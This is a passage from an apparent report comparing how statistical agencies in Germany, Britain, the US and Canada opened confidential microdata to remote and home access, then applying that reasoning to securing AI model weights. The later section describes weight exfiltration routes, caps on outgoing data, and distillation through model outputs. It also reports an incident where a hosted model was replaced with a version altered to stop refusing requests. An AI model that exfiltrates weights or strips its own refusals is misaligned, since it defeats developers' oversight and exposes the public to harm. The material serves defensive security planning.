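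Vom Berge and colleagues cite a legal commentary that considers whether "areas" could describe a function instead of a physical place. If so, a remote connection might qualify, but it would at least have to be equivalent to physical presence. They object that this requirement would defeat the purpose of remote access and differ sharply from practice elsewhere in Europe. They conclude that the statistical offices need an amendment to the Act, or at least a clarification.

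IAB has slightly more freedom. Its part of the Social Code also limits it to transmitting de facto anonymous data to outside researchers, but another section permits the transfer of social records that are not anonymous. Before such a transfer, IAB and the federal labour ministry must both examine why the project needs the records, and IAB must tailor the file to that project. This procedure doesn't suit a centre that serves hundreds of projects with the same standard files.

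De facto anonymity depends on the contents of a file, but also on who may use the data, where they work, what else they know and what their contract forbids. A file on a well-controlled remote desktop can therefore keep more detail than one that researchers download and still count as de facto anonymous. Both services later based their remote desktops on this reasoning, which resembles the Five Safes.

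### What researchers could use during the closures

Remote execution was the main alternative to a visit, and researchers could use it from home. Staff at the statistical offices had to run the researchers' code on the real data.

IAB had a more convenient system. Since 2015 it had used JoSuA, a web application that runs researchers' code automatically in one of two modes. In "Internal Use" mode, a script checks the results for confidentiality and the researcher sees them as preview images, which nobody may download, copy out or photograph. In "Presentation/Publication" mode, staff check the results by hand, and the researcher can then download them. An economist could therefore revise a wage model at home several times a day and wait for a manual check only for the final tables. This probably made home access to the records themselves less urgent, at least for IAB's users.

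Researchers in Germany still could not access official microdata from home a year and a half into the pandemic. RatSWD's *Datenbasierte Forschung in Deutschland stärken* (1 October 2021) described visits and remote execution as the usual routes to the statistical offices' data, and said that pandemic measures had made visits harder.

German research data centres had the technology for remote access. Vom Berge and colleagues report that centres such as the Leibniz Institute for Educational Trajectories and the German Centre for Higher Education Research and Science Studies had already offered remote desktops for survey data for some time. The obstacles to doing the same for official records were legal and procedural.

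### The German Data Forum's call for a change in the law

The German Data Forum (RatSWD) had wanted remote access before the pandemic. Its 2019 paper cited the Nordic and Dutch statistical offices as models because they let researchers connect from their own workplaces. The Forum repeated the request in its 2021 recommendations to the newly elected parliament, using the pandemic as evidence of what data analysis could contribute in a crisis.

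Ten elected researchers and ten representatives of major data producers sit on the Forum, so it represents data producers as well as frustrated users. It asked parliament to make any legal changes needed for remote access to the most sensitive official data, and to give the centres enough money to build the service. It also wanted the centres to test the technology on less sensitive data without waiting for any legal change, and to involve researchers in planning the pilots.

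Its broader proposal was a Research Data Act. Parliament would pass one general law that made data from public administration available for research in principle, instead of adding a research clause to each law on tax, schools or employment. The Forum also asked for a wider legal basis for linking records, which would help with questions that need data covered by different laws, such as how schooling affects later earnings.

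In November 2023 the Verein für Socialpolitik (2023), the association of German-speaking economists, was still asking for clear and uniform legal rules on remote desktop access.

The law explains only part of the delay. The centres could start with less sensitive data under existing rules, as the Forum had suggested in 2021, and both services eventually did. Vom Berge and colleagues write that this took years of planning and a willingness to compromise. Each service had to analyse the risks, write a contract and prepare special versions of its files. In Britain, the UK Data Service already had a remote desktop and mainly needed data owners' consent to extend it to homes.

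### IAB's remote desktop

The remote desktop at IAB's research data centre (FDZ) was running by November 2024. The FDZ's *New data access mode* announced it for German research institutions, with two datasets, the Sample of Integrated Labour Market Biographies and the Establishment History Panel. By June 2026 the service also covered a sample that links employers with their employees and another of people who had received basic income support. The FDZ's *Meet-the-Data kompakt* slides also list the IAB Establishment Panel, a survey of employers.

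Dummert (2026), in *Access to confidential data*, writes that IAB added the service because visits and remote execution had drawbacks for researchers and because the centre had to maintain workstations at many sites. These problems existed before 2020, so the pandemic seems to have strengthened an earlier case for remote access.

IAB gives each project two copies of its data. One contains every approved variable unaltered. In the other, IAB has disguised the finer levels of especially sensitive variables, such as the district where someone lives, a detailed occupation, or nationality. Researchers on the remote desktop can open only the disguised copy.

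To disguise a variable, IAB usually shuffles its values at random between records within a larger unit. For example, it swaps districts only within the same federal state. In an invented state with two districts of 1,000 workers each, monthly pay might average 4,000 euros in one district and 3,000 in the other. After the shuffle, each district label covers a random mixture of workers, so both averages come out close to 3,500 and the gap almost disappears. The state average is still exactly 3,500. Someone who recognised a worker from other details would also probably see the wrong district.

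IAB limits some of the distortion. When it shuffles industries, it accounts for business size so that a large factory does not end up in an industry of tiny firms. For commuters, it tries to roughly preserve the relationship between home and workplace. But it assigns months of birth at random.

Researchers cannot export anything from the remote desktop, and the FDZ's *Remote data access via remote desktop* tells them to treat results that use disguised variables as provisional. A typical project involves these steps:

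1. In the office, the researcher logs in through a browser with a password and a six-digit code from a smartphone.
2. She looks through the disguised records and writes her code in Stata.
3. She uploads the code to JoSuA, which runs it on the unaltered data and shows her a preview.
4. She submits a shorter version that produces only the results she wants to publish, and staff check them.

The system switches between the two copies automatically, so she doesn't need to change any file names. In the invented state, her first table shows almost no pay gap between the districts, while the preview in step 3 shows the full gap of 1,000 euros. This procedure prevents anyone from accidentally publishing the distorted figure, and the final results lose no precision. But a researcher who studies districts works in step 2 with numbers she cannot trust, and must return to JoSuA whenever she needs to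 check whether a pattern is real.

She may do steps 3 and 4 anywhere, but step 2 only on her employer's premises. From home she can see checked previews of results from the real data, but not the disguised rows. The office rule applies even to projects with no sensitive variables, for which the two copies are identical.

The employer must commit to a data security concept, which lists minimum measures, including locked offices, encryption and up-to-date software. Researchers have to lock or minimise the screen if an unauthorised person might see it. Penalties for breaking the contract range from a warning to permanent exclusion of the whole institution.

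Anyone who wants to look at the unaltered sensitive variables, or at a dataset not yet on the remote desktop, still has to visit a safe room. Those who do not need to see the rows can use remote execution. Researchers at foreign institutions have only these two options, because the remote desktop is restricted to German institutions. This affects many teams, since about half of IAB's user projects had collaborators abroad in 2024.

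### Linking one safe room to another centre's data

Other projects tried to shorten the journey to a safe room. IAB had already done so for its own data, which by 2024 researchers could use at 20 sites in seven countries, including one at the University of California, Berkeley. Under the FDZ's *On-site Use and Remote Data Access*, researchers in the rooms in the United States, Canada and the UK work with versions that have additional anonymisation, but they can still send code to run on the original data.

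RDCnet, a network of German research data centres, is meant to let researchers use one centre's data from a room at another. Murray and Pedrique (2025) describe the design in *Remote-Desktop-Verarbeitung sensibler Forschungsdaten*. A researcher sits at a secured workstation at one centre and opens a virtual desktop that runs elsewhere, so her data don't have to be stored in that room. She might travel across her own city instead of across the country, and each centre would need fewer rooms.

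The network began with a pilot that tested only the connections between centres. According to the workshop slides *Pilotnetzwerk*, each centre created a test account on its system and passed the connection details to the others, which entered them on their own terminals. The accounts gave no access to sensitive data or internal systems, so the pilot could not test the protection of real records.

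GESIS, a social science institute that also runs a research data centre, went further in its trial link with the UK Data Service. *Tested connections between partners with live data and researcher projects* (2022), a milestone report from the EU-funded Social Sciences & Humanities Open Cloud (SSHOC), describes tests on real data for real research projects. The partners completed this stage in April 2022, but the trial was not a response to the pandemic, because the EU project had started in January 2019. GESIS and the UK Data Service also belong to the International Data Access Network, as do IAB and providers in France and the Netherlands.

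Linked rooms would have helped little in March 2020, when both the British and German safe rooms closed. A university room linked to the statistical offices' servers would also probably not qualify for formally anonymous records, because the Act refers to secured areas of the offices themselves. RDCnet is likely to be more useful for centres whose data fall outside the Act.

### How the two services set up their remote desktops

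The remote desktop of the statistical offices began regular operation on 1 January 2025. Like IAB, the offices had to make files de facto anonymous, but they chose a different method. Vom Berge and colleagues describe three options:

- Remove detail from a standard file that every project uses.
- Remove detail separately for each project, according to what it needs.
- Disguise sensitive values on the screen and run the final analysis on the original data.

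The statistical offices chose the standard file, and IAB chose the disguised one. Both rejected separate files for each project as too much work. The table compares the two services as of June 2026.

| | IAB | Statistical offices |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers see | Disguised values in sensitive variables | True values, but fewer variables and broader categories |
| Data | Mainly labour market records | Hospital cases 2008–2023; microcensus from 2018 |
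| Eligible institutions | In Germany | In the European Union |
| Place of work | Employer's premises | Employer's premises |
| Software | Stata | Stata and R |
| How results leave | Researcher runs the code again through JoSuA, then staff check | Staff check results from the remote desktop and send them |

At the statistical offices, researchers can use their results directly after the check, but they never get back the detail the offices removed. The hospital file on the remote desktop has 47 of the 78 variables available in a safe room. In this file, the offices have disguised each hospital's identity, grouped everyone aged 90 or over together and left out any location below the federal state.

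The microcensus, an annual survey of one per cent of households, keeps more geographical detail. Its remote version divides Germany into about 150 areas of around 500,000 inhabitants each, whereas the downloadable version shows only the 16 states. The survey needs less protection because 99 out of 100 people are not in it, so someone who finds a row that fits a neighbour cannot be sure that it doesn't describe another person with the same details. The hospital file lacks this safeguard because it covers every inpatient case billed at standard rates.

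The offices have decided not to offer a file for business statistics for now, because they would have to remove so much to hide individual firms that it would be useless for many research questions. Economists who study firms therefore still need a safe room or remote execution.

The statistical offices have gone further than IAB to prevent people from photographing or recording the screen. Their software blocks screenshots, video streaming and programs that record keystrokes, and does not open the statistics packages if this protection is off. It also displays the user's account name and login time as a watermark in five places on the screen, so the office can trace a phone photograph to an account if one turns up later. The watermark deters photography better than a contract alone, but it does not stop people copying a few rows by hand.

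### The position in 2026

The two services still offered only a few datasets on their remote desktops in June 2026, because each one requires extra preparation. The statistical offices eventually want to cover as many subjects as possible, and they choose new files according to demand. IAB can use its shuffling method for nearly all its administrative data, but surveys are harder. It would need a separate method for each survey and would have to revise it every round as the questions change.

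The Research Data Act that the Forum had proposed was still under discussion. The federal research ministry had published its main points in 2024, but vom Berge and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what the bill would contain or whether parliament would pass it. They hope the law will make remote desktops the normal route to official microdata and let researchers use formally anonymous records on them.

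Even that might not let researchers work from home. Both services forbid it in their contracts, including for de facto anonymous files that the law already lets them send to universities. Vom Berge and colleagues do not explain the ban, but the place of work is one of the conditions that make a file de facto anonymous. If the services allowed home working under the present law, they might have to remove more detail from the data or add other safeguards.

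## The risk arguments compared, and the evidence for them

The table compares the German services with the agencies that allowed home access. The three middle columns describe the emergency arrangements of 2020.

| Body | Who decided | Who could see records at home | Device and place | Who checked the place | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | ONS and the data owners | Accredited researchers with important or urgent projects, if their employer had an agreement | Employer's computer and VPN, in the UK | The employer answered for its staff | Home access if every dataset and the employer's agreement allow it |
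| UK Data Service | Data owners | Researchers whose data owners agreed | Home computer linked to the office computer | The researcher signed a declaration | An option for eligible projects, on the employer's device |
| Scotland's National Safe Haven | Data controllers and an approval panel | Researchers on projects with amended permissions | Home, over a VPN | The researcher | Remote connection is the most common route |
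| US Census Bureau | The Bureau and any agency whose data the project used | Researchers with approved projects, in December 2020 only on Title 13 data | A home workspace with the room's restrictions | The Bureau, by random audit | Permanent programme with yearly video inspections |
| Statistics Canada | The agency | 15 academics working on COVID-19 | Agency laptop | Unclear | Remote platforms for government and universities |
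| German statistical offices and IAB | Federal law and the centres | Nobody | Remote execution only | Not applicable | Remote desktop on the employer's premises |

In 2020, home access went almost entirely to people who had already passed an agency's checks. ONS and Statistics Canada also considered what the research was for, while the Census Bureau and the UK Data Service did not require the work to be urgent. The Census Bureau made the most explicit provision for checking homes itself, whereas the British services relied on the employer or on the researcher's word.

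### What each argument does to the risk

Agencies gave five main reasons for allowing home access: the research was urgent, they had chosen the people and projects carefully, the data stayed on the server, the files were not very sensitive, and a pilot had gone well. Some of these reduce the risk, and others are reasons to accept it.

A rough formula helps to tell the risk arguments apart. An agency's expected harm in a year is N × p × h, where N is the number of researchers with access, p is the chance that a given researcher exposes a record during the year, and h is the harm the exposure does. An agency can lower any of the three, or decide that the research is worth the expected harm.

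Urgency does not change p or h, but an agency that admits only urgent projects reduces N. Suppose an agency has 1,000 researchers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of exposing a record in a safe room and twice that chance at home. In a normal year it should expect one exposure. If the rooms close and it lets 100 people work from home, it should expect 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 exposures, which is fewer than in a normal year but more than if it let nobody work. The agency accepts that added risk for the sake of the research.

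Agencies rarely make this trade in ordinary times. In *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026) suggest this is because society as a whole benefits from the research, while the data provider bears the cost and the privacy risk. They therefore expect providers to allow less access than would be best for everyone. In 2020, governments needed some of the results themselves, so the people who carried the risk were close to the people who benefited. That may explain why ONS and Statistics Canada both started with research for the pandemic response.

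Choosing people carefully should lower p, but the agencies mostly relied on vetting they had done before the pandemic. They added a security course at the UK Data Service, more training and audits at the Census Bureau, and commitments from employers at ONS. These additions may have made people more careful, but nobody seems to have measured whether they did. Green and Ritchie defend the Five Safes but make fun of a plan that skips the ethics review because the data will go only to trusted people who promise to look after them. They write that such a plan uses the framework, but not necessarily to good effect.

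Keeping the data on the server lowers h by making it hard to take a whole file. Someone who photographed a screen of 40 rows every five seconds would capture 28,800 rows an hour, and would need about 1,300 hours for a file the size of the English education records, which cover some 38 million people. Screen-recording software could do this unattended, but it would still be far slower than copying the file. The server does much less to protect any one person in the data, because someone who wants to know a neighbour's income needs only one row.

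This is a strong argument against sending researchers a copy of the data, but a weaker one for moving them out of a room where the terminals already used a server.

Using less sensitive files lowers h, and often p as well, because the files contain less that people could recognise or be tempted by. Green and Ritchie report Ritchie's suggestion that agencies should decide last how much detail to keep in the data, once they know who needs the data, for what purpose and by what route. The German services did roughly this when they prepared special files for their remote desktops. ONS and the Census Bureau mostly took each file as it was and used its sensitivity or legal status to decide where people could work. Statistics Canada did some of both. In 2021 its staff were exploring a partnership with the Canadian Institute for Health Information that could produce less sensitive health files for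 its virtual lab, according to a Statistics Canada newsletter. Less sensitive files are less useful to researchers who need the missing detail.

A pilot doesn't lower the risk either, except by keeping N small for a while. Its value is in what the agency learns. The Canadian team asked its pilot users about their experience and began to act on their recommendations. That feedback is useful, but it is little evidence about leaks. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, date the Census Bureau's pilot to 2019 and count 83 projects with virtual access by mid-2021.

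As with ONS's first tranche, a record without leaks would leave some doubt about the true leak rate, and fewer projects would leave more. If each project has a chance p of a leak in a year, the chance of no leaks in n projects is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So a year without leaks in 83 projects would rule out, at the usual 95% level, a rate above about 3.6% a year, but not one just below it. At 3.6%, a service with 868 projects, as ONS had in July 2026, would have about 31 leaks a year. The true rate is probably far lower, but a pilot of this size cannot show that.

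### Hostile intruders and honest mistakes

How worrying home access looks depends on the kind of person the agency plans for. An agency can plan for an intruder who wants to identify somebody and has the skill and time to try. Measures such as k-anonymity fit this approach because they show how well an intruder could guess. Such an agency will see a home as a place where nobody is watching, and will want to block screenshots, disguise values or keep the file in a secure room.

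Felix Ritchie and his colleagues argue that people who get access are much more likely to slip up or cut corners than to steal, because they have passed a test, signed an agreement and built careers that depend on the data. Green and Ritchie say a project leader should design the system around what users can reliably learn and what training cannot remove, such as "the human fondness for short cuts". They also treat a badly designed procedure as a risk in itself. Ritchie uses the same reasoning to object to tying home users to one address.

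Green and Ritchie give an example from remote execution. Bleninger and colleagues showed in 2011 that results from such systems could reveal confidential information, and suggested restricting the results. Ritchie replied in 2019 that the problem lay with the researchers and that controls on people might work better. Restricting results would protect against someone who builds a query to extract a person's income, but it would also deny every honest user some results. Training would burden honest users less, but would do little to stop someone who builds such a query on purpose.

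In *Not fit for Purpose*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts doubt that an agency can identify safe people at all. They point out that defence and intelligence services spend heavily on vetting, yet some of the people they clear still betray them. People's motives also change after the check. A breach need not involve a sophisticated enemy, because curiosity about a neighbour, friend or partner is often enough, and they argue that the temptation is strong when there is little chance of getting caught. In a separate submission on Australia's plans for data sharing, Culnane and Rubinstein raise the case of an accredited party that dishonestly passes data on or uses them for another purpose.

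Working from home could weaken deterrence by making researchers less likely to be caught. Suppose a researcher weighs the pleasure of looking at someone's data against the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the size of the punishment. If moving home cuts the chance of detection from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the punishment would have to be 100 times as heavy to deter this person equally. The five-year prison sentence in American law was already severe, and lawmakers are unlikely to multiply it by 100. Most researchers do not reason like this, since they also care about their reputation and about the people in the data, but the critics are worried about the few who do.

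Green and Ritchie answer that the critics treat "safe" as an absolute standard, show that no such standard exists, and so attack a straw man. This is only partly fair. The critics do complain that agencies have no objective standard, but they also write that safety is a point on a scale, and that organisations are unlikely to apply one consistently. Green and Ritchie agree that the controls are scales but give no unit for measuring them, so an agency still has to judge how much extra training compensates for letting a researcher work unsupervised.

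The critics also object that agencies assess risk only once, although it changes over time. The Census Bureau and ONS partly address this with yearly checks of home workspaces and employers, but neither check would detect a change in a researcher's motives.

The most useful disagreement between the two sides is about who should have to provide evidence. Ritchie wants data owners to justify any rule stricter than home working, and Green and Ritchie describe a wider movement towards "default-open" access, which an Australian government department formalised in 2016. An agency that plans for an intruder would instead require evidence from those who want to relax the rules. When there is little evidence either way, whoever has to supply it tends to lose, so the choice of default largely determines the outcome.

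Many real breaches are not clearly either mistakes or professional theft. Some of the people who connected to ONS without the VPN did so deliberately, but ONS did not accuse them of wanting to steal anything. A researcher who looks up her former husband also acts deliberately, but she is not a professional thief.

Staff in a safe room would probably not notice someone looking up her former husband, because the search would look like ordinary work. A log of commands on the server might show it, whether she was in the room or at home. But a room would have prevented the breaches of the VPN rule, because its terminals connect only in the approved way. Working from home therefore increases the risk of curious searches, which were already possible in the room, much less than it increases the risks that a room's walls, door and terminals control.

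The known cases, such as the counts that UK Data Service users mentioned in emails to the support team, mostly support Ritchie's view. But those breaches are known because the users' own emails revealed them. A researcher who photographs a screen would not email the support team about it, so honest mistakes would dominate the known cases even if deliberate breaches were fairly common.

### What the published incidents can show

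To find out whether home access led to more leaks, an agency would need the number of breaches before and after the change, the number of people or hours in each period, and an equal chance of detecting a breach in both. The agencies' published accounts do not provide all of this. ONS, the UK Data Service and Statistics Canada each described some breaches, but did not give separate rates for homes and rooms. The account by two Scottish researchers and Nagaraj and Tranchero's count of the Census Bureau's projects include no incident figures or audit results. The British services set out their penalties but not how often they had imposed them. Staff at secure facilities told Ritchie that nobody had reported a risk to confidentiality, but people can report only the risks they notice.

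Home access has run for six years in the UK and the United States without a prominent case of a researcher publishing something like a list of names and incomes. If a researcher had published such a list, the agency, the newspapers and the people on it would probably have found out, so the lack of a known case is some evidence that large, visible leaks are rare.

It is much weaker evidence about small leaks that nobody sees. Suppose a researcher's flatmate reads the diagnosis of the vet in the invented town over his shoulder and repeats it to a friend. The server records a normal session, and the researcher may not know that anyone looked. If the gossip ever reaches the vet, she is more likely to suspect her doctor's receptionist than a statistical agency, so nobody involved both knows about the breach and has a reason to report it.

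Under these conditions, reported breaches can fall while real ones rise. Suppose researchers in the rooms cause four leaks a year and staff notice half of them, so the agency reports two. After the move home, researchers cause eight leaks a year, but the agency notices and reports only one.

The earlier calculation for pilots changes in the same way if an agency would notice only a fraction d of leaks. A clean record over n projects then rules out rates above about 3/(n × d), instead of 3/n. With 83 projects and a one in ten chance of noticing, the limit rises from 3.6% to more than a third of projects each year. Almost nobody believes the rate is that high, but that doubt is based on what people know about researchers, not on the clean record.

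A count of zero is more informative for breaches that leave a trace. A server can record a login from an unapproved address, simultaneous sessions under one name, or an attempt to copy out a file. An agency could publish the rate of these events per thousand hours of use, separately for rooms, offices and homes. It could also publish the results of random checks. If it called 200 home users without warning and found another adult in view of the screen in six cases, it could estimate the share at 3%, with some uncertainty. Inspections by appointment would not give such an estimate, because users could prepare for them.

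Agencies have reasons both for and against publishing more. In August 2024, GAO brought together 29 experts and stakeholders to discuss the US statistical system. Participants named new risks to privacy and confidentiality among the threats to public trust, and their suggestions included more transparency. But agencies depend on people agreeing to answer surveys, and response rates are already falling. An agency that published an honest count of small breaches might lose respondents to one that kept no count.

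### What easier access is worth

The evidence on benefits is better, though it concerns access at nearby centres rather than from home. Until 2019, almost every outside economist who wanted to use the Census Bureau's confidential files had to work in one of its centres. Nagaraj and Tranchero used the spread of 31 centres between 1994 and 2019 to measure the effects of easier access.

A simple comparison of those who use the data with those who do not would mislead, because economists with more money or better ideas are also more likely to apply. So Nagaraj and Tranchero compared economists whose university got a centre with similar economists elsewhere, before and after it opened, whether or not they used it. Their sample covers 10,060 empirical economists in the United States and 155,720 person-years from 1990 to 2019. The main equation is

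y(i,j,t) = α + β × Post(j,t) + μ(i) + δ(t) × ω(j) + ε(i,j,t)

Here y is the output of economist i at university j in year t, such as the number of papers in leading journals. Post is 1 once the economist has had a centre at her own university and 0 before. The term μ controls for lasting differences between economists, and δ × ω controls for changes over time shared by universities of similar research standing. The coefficient β is the effect of having a centre on campus. In an invented example, if output rises from 0.10 to 0.16 papers a year where a centre opens and from 0.10 to 0.13 at similar universities without one, the estimated effect is 0.03.

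This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Nagaraj and Tranchero found no sign of a difference in the years before a centre opened. Their interviews suggested that timing often depended on chance events, such as a change of university leadership, and that the National Science Foundation, which helped pay for the centres, wanted them spread across the country. Stanford had to wait until 2010 because Berkeley already had one nearby.

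The estimated effects were large. The number of papers using the confidential data rose by about 0.006 per economist per year, against an average of 0.005, so it more than doubled. The number of papers in leading journals rose by 0.023, against an average of 0.126, or about 18%. Output weighted by citations rose by 25 to 35%, and government reports and other policy documents cited the economists' work more often.

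For a group of 100 empirical economists, these figures mean about 2.3 more papers a year in leading journals, but only 0.6 more that use the data. Most of the gain must therefore have come from work that did not use the centre's files. When Nagaraj and Tranchero excluded economists who had used the data directly, the effects shrank by only 21 to 25%. They attribute the remaining effect to economists who learned from colleagues' work, took up related topics and copied the research designs.

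The effect on people who never entered the room is so large that something else might also have improved at those universities. The checks make this less likely. Theoretical economists, who have little use for the data, did not become more productive, and there were no gains in departments where nobody used the data. The result held for universities in the same city that did not host the centre, and hosts did not hire more people or win more grants. Nagaraj and Tranchero acknowledge that they could not track changes in economists' connections with journal editors, or separate the effect of one dataset from another.

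Use of the data fell by more than half over the first 50 miles from a centre, and one administrator told Nagaraj and colleagues that an hour's commute was enough to stop a researcher from applying. Economists with outside funding could hire an assistant to obtain clearance and go to the room in their place. Beyond about five miles, use was mainly limited to people with such funding.

The people who use the data are also an established group. Nagaraj and colleagues found that 589 of 91,570 papers published by US-based economists between 1991 and 2019 used the Bureau's confidential data. Of these 589, 59% had an author who had already published in one of the top five journals, compared with 38% of other papers. Papers that used the data were 50% more likely to appear in a top-five journal than other papers by the same author. This probably overstates what the data add, since researchers are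 likely to go through the long approval process only for their best ideas.

Nagaraj and Tranchero also estimated whether the centres were worth the money. They put the yearly cost of a centre at up to $185,000, of which 77% goes on economics, and the value of one more paper in a leading journal at $26,916, based on what universities pay their staff. By simple division, a centre would need about 5.3 additional papers a year to cover that share of its costs. At 0.023 additional papers per economist per year, that takes about 230 empirical economists, more than most universities have. In their own fuller calculation, a centre clearly pays for itself if four or five universities share it. Neither calculation includes the risk of a leak.

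These results make it plausible that home access raises use, since it removes the journey that kept people away, and Nagaraj and Tranchero see them as support for the Bureau's virtual access. The size of the effect may not be the same, however, because most of the measured gain came through colleagues, who hear about the data when a campus centre brings users together. Researchers who log in from home may save the journey but miss those conversations. The sample also ends in 2019, before papers based on home access could appear, and covers only economists in one country, who had faced unusually high barriers.

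Someone could now run a similar study of home access. British universities signed their agreements with ONS at different times, and Canadian centres moved to the new platform one after another, so researchers at one university could connect from home months or years before similar researchers elsewhere. The staggered dates could also help to compare breaches, if the agencies counted those in homes and those in data centre rooms separately.

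## Taking survey records and taking model weights

A single survey record can harm someone as soon as an outsider reads it, but a thief who wants to run an AI model needs almost all of its weights. When researchers worked on confidential records at home, the main worries were that someone would read the screen or photograph it with a phone. For a large model, the connection that carries data out of the server matters much more, although a thief could still gain from photographing some smaller items.

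### What weights are, and what a copy allows

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers in many layers, and turns the result into a prediction of the text that comes next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, a toy model computes 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. A large model may have a trillion weights. One weight means nothing by itself, whereas one row of the invented town's file reveals the vet's diagnosis.

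*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why weights are worth stealing. It cites training costs of 78 million US dollars for GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who has the weights avoids the cost of training. They need only the model's architecture (the plan of its layers), which they might work out from the weights, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

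A thief can also alter the model. A company that offers a model online can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch how people use it and close accounts, but it cannot control a stolen copy in these ways. In November 2026 Prime Intellect, a company that hosts openly published models, disclosed that an intruder had replaced one of them for 53 hours with a version altered to stop refusing requests. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this version refused almost nothing in safety tests but scored the same as the original on two capability tests. The original weights were public and did not have to be stolen, but a thief with secret weights could presumably alter them in the same way.

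### How long a copy would take

The table compares three thefts. It assumes that a screen shows 50 rows of 50 characters, or 2,500 bytes, and that a thief photographs one screen a second. The model has a trillion weights of one byte each. The table also assumes that each byte takes up one character on the screen, which understates the time needed to photograph the model. An open gigabit connection carries 125 million bytes a second, and the capped connection allows 100 megabytes a day.

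| | One person's record | File of 10,000 records | Model with a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 50 bytes | 500 kilobytes | 1 terabyte |
| Screens to photograph | 1 | 200 | 400 million |
| Time to photograph | 1 second | Just over 3 minutes | Over 12 years |
| Time over the open connection | Instant | Instant | 2.2 hours |
| Time over the capped connection | Instant | About 7 minutes | About 27 years |

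Real survey files often have hundreds of columns. If each group of 50 records filled ten screens, photographing the file would take about 33 minutes, which still fits into one session.

Smaller models are easier to take. Copying one with 100 billion weights would take about 13 minutes over the open connection and 2.7 years over the capped one. Developers can also store weights less precisely, which shrinks the file with some loss of quality. A facility should therefore do this calculation for the smallest version that a thief would still find useful.

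### What the room and the server each protect

The cap barely protects survey records, since all 10,000 could leave in seven minutes. The room's other controls protect them better, because they keep out phones and onlookers, and staff check results before anything leaves. When researchers work from home, the agency relies on them to keep phones and onlookers away.

A ban on phones does almost nothing to stop someone copying all of a model's weights. Copying them requires getting a terabyte off the server, and whether that is possible doesn't depend on whether the researcher is in a supervised room or at home.

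This holds only if the weights are kept solely on the server. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, and expects companies to confine the weights to data centres. A terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so if the computer in a room holds the weights, the door and the lockers become the main protection, as they were for the floppy disks of the 1980s.

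*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public design for the outgoing connection. It is a draft from a non-profit task force whose members include security engineers from AI companies. It proposes keeping the weights, and every machine that works directly on them, in an isolated "weight enclave" inside a single building. Hardware at the enclave's boundary would limit how much data can leave per day, so that even an undetected theft would take too long to be worthwhile.

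A facility can set the cap by dividing the size of the model by the time a theft should take. For a one-terabyte model and a theft time of three years, the cap would be about 913 megabytes a day. Unlike vetting or training, the cap doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the researcher, so it limits an honest researcher, a bribed one and an intruder using a stolen password equally.

Thiergart and colleagues state that this works only if the model is much larger than the results that have to leave. A research facility can meet this condition more easily than a public service. If ten researchers each take out a megabyte of tables and notes a day, they use a tenth of the 100-megabyte cap. A service that sends 1,000 words a day to each of a million customers sends out 6 gigabytes a day, at six bytes a word. Someone who could use all of that traffic could move a terabyte in less than six months.

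Home access makes the condition harder to meet, because the picture of the desktop also has to leave the server. If it averages one megabit a second, it comes to 3.6 gigabytes over eight hours, 36 times the daily cap. If a facility raised the cap to let ten people work this way, a terabyte could leave in about four weeks. The statistical agencies did not have this problem, because they never relied on limiting the total amount of data that left. They treated the desktop picture as harmless as long as only the authorised researcher saw it.

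A room inside the boundary avoids the problem because the picture never crosses the capped connection, but the room would have to be in the same building as the weights. A SafePod at a distant university would not avoid it, because the server would have to send the picture across the capped connection. A facility could also let people at home send text commands and receive short text replies. A cap of 100 megabytes a day would leave ample room for this, but researchers would lose the graphical tools they use to explore.

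The cap also limits where researchers can analyse a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 one-byte numbers per token, one token yields a megabyte of activations. The whole daily cap would cover 100 tokens, or about 75 words. Researchers would therefore have to analyse activations where the weights are held and take out only summaries, much as they do with survey records. Thiergart and colleagues accordingly put this kind of research inside the enclave.

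### Smaller things worth taking

A cap on outgoing data protects only what is too large to send under it, and model outputs are much smaller than the weights. Someone can collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique known as distillation. A cap of 100 megabytes a day would allow about 17 million words out daily, or around 6 billion a year.

For this reason Thiergart and colleagues count outputs among the assets to protect. They suggest sending out less, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or by combining results inside the enclave. RAND also recommends limiting queries per account, starting at the third of its five security levels.

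Statistical agencies already control outputs more tightly, because in most of their services staff check results before release. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, or about 0.7 megabytes. It would take about 140 people to read everything the cap allows out. If a single checker had to read everything before release, a terabyte would take about 3,800 years. Staff can check survey tables against a rule of thumb, such as a minimum of ten people per count, but there is no comparably simple test for whether a page of model output would help someone copy the model.

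Part of a model's weights is of little use for running the model, since each layer works on the output of the one before, but it could still show how the developer built the model. Some small sets of weights are also valuable, such as the additional weights developers train to adapt a model to a task while leaving the original ones unchanged. If this set were a thousandth the size of a trillion-weight model, it would be a gigabyte, and someone could copy it out in ten days without exceeding the cap. It would help only someone who already had the original model, for example because the developer had published it.

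Know-how is the smallest thing worth taking. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report, covers the techniques that developers use to train and run better models. An important technique can fit in a few lines of code or leak in an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that such ideas have no natural "size defense". A stolen idea is worth less than stolen weights to a thief without the computing power and engineers to use it, but a capable rival could apply it to every later model.

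Researchers who examine a model closely may well see some of this know-how on their screens. A room with no phones or onlookers protects the know-how in the same way as the vet's diagnosis. At the fourth of their five levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow remote work on sensitive techniques only from approved fixed locations, similar to the registered home addresses used by ONS and the US Census Bureau. At the fifth level, they allow no remote work on these techniques.

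### Who would steal weights

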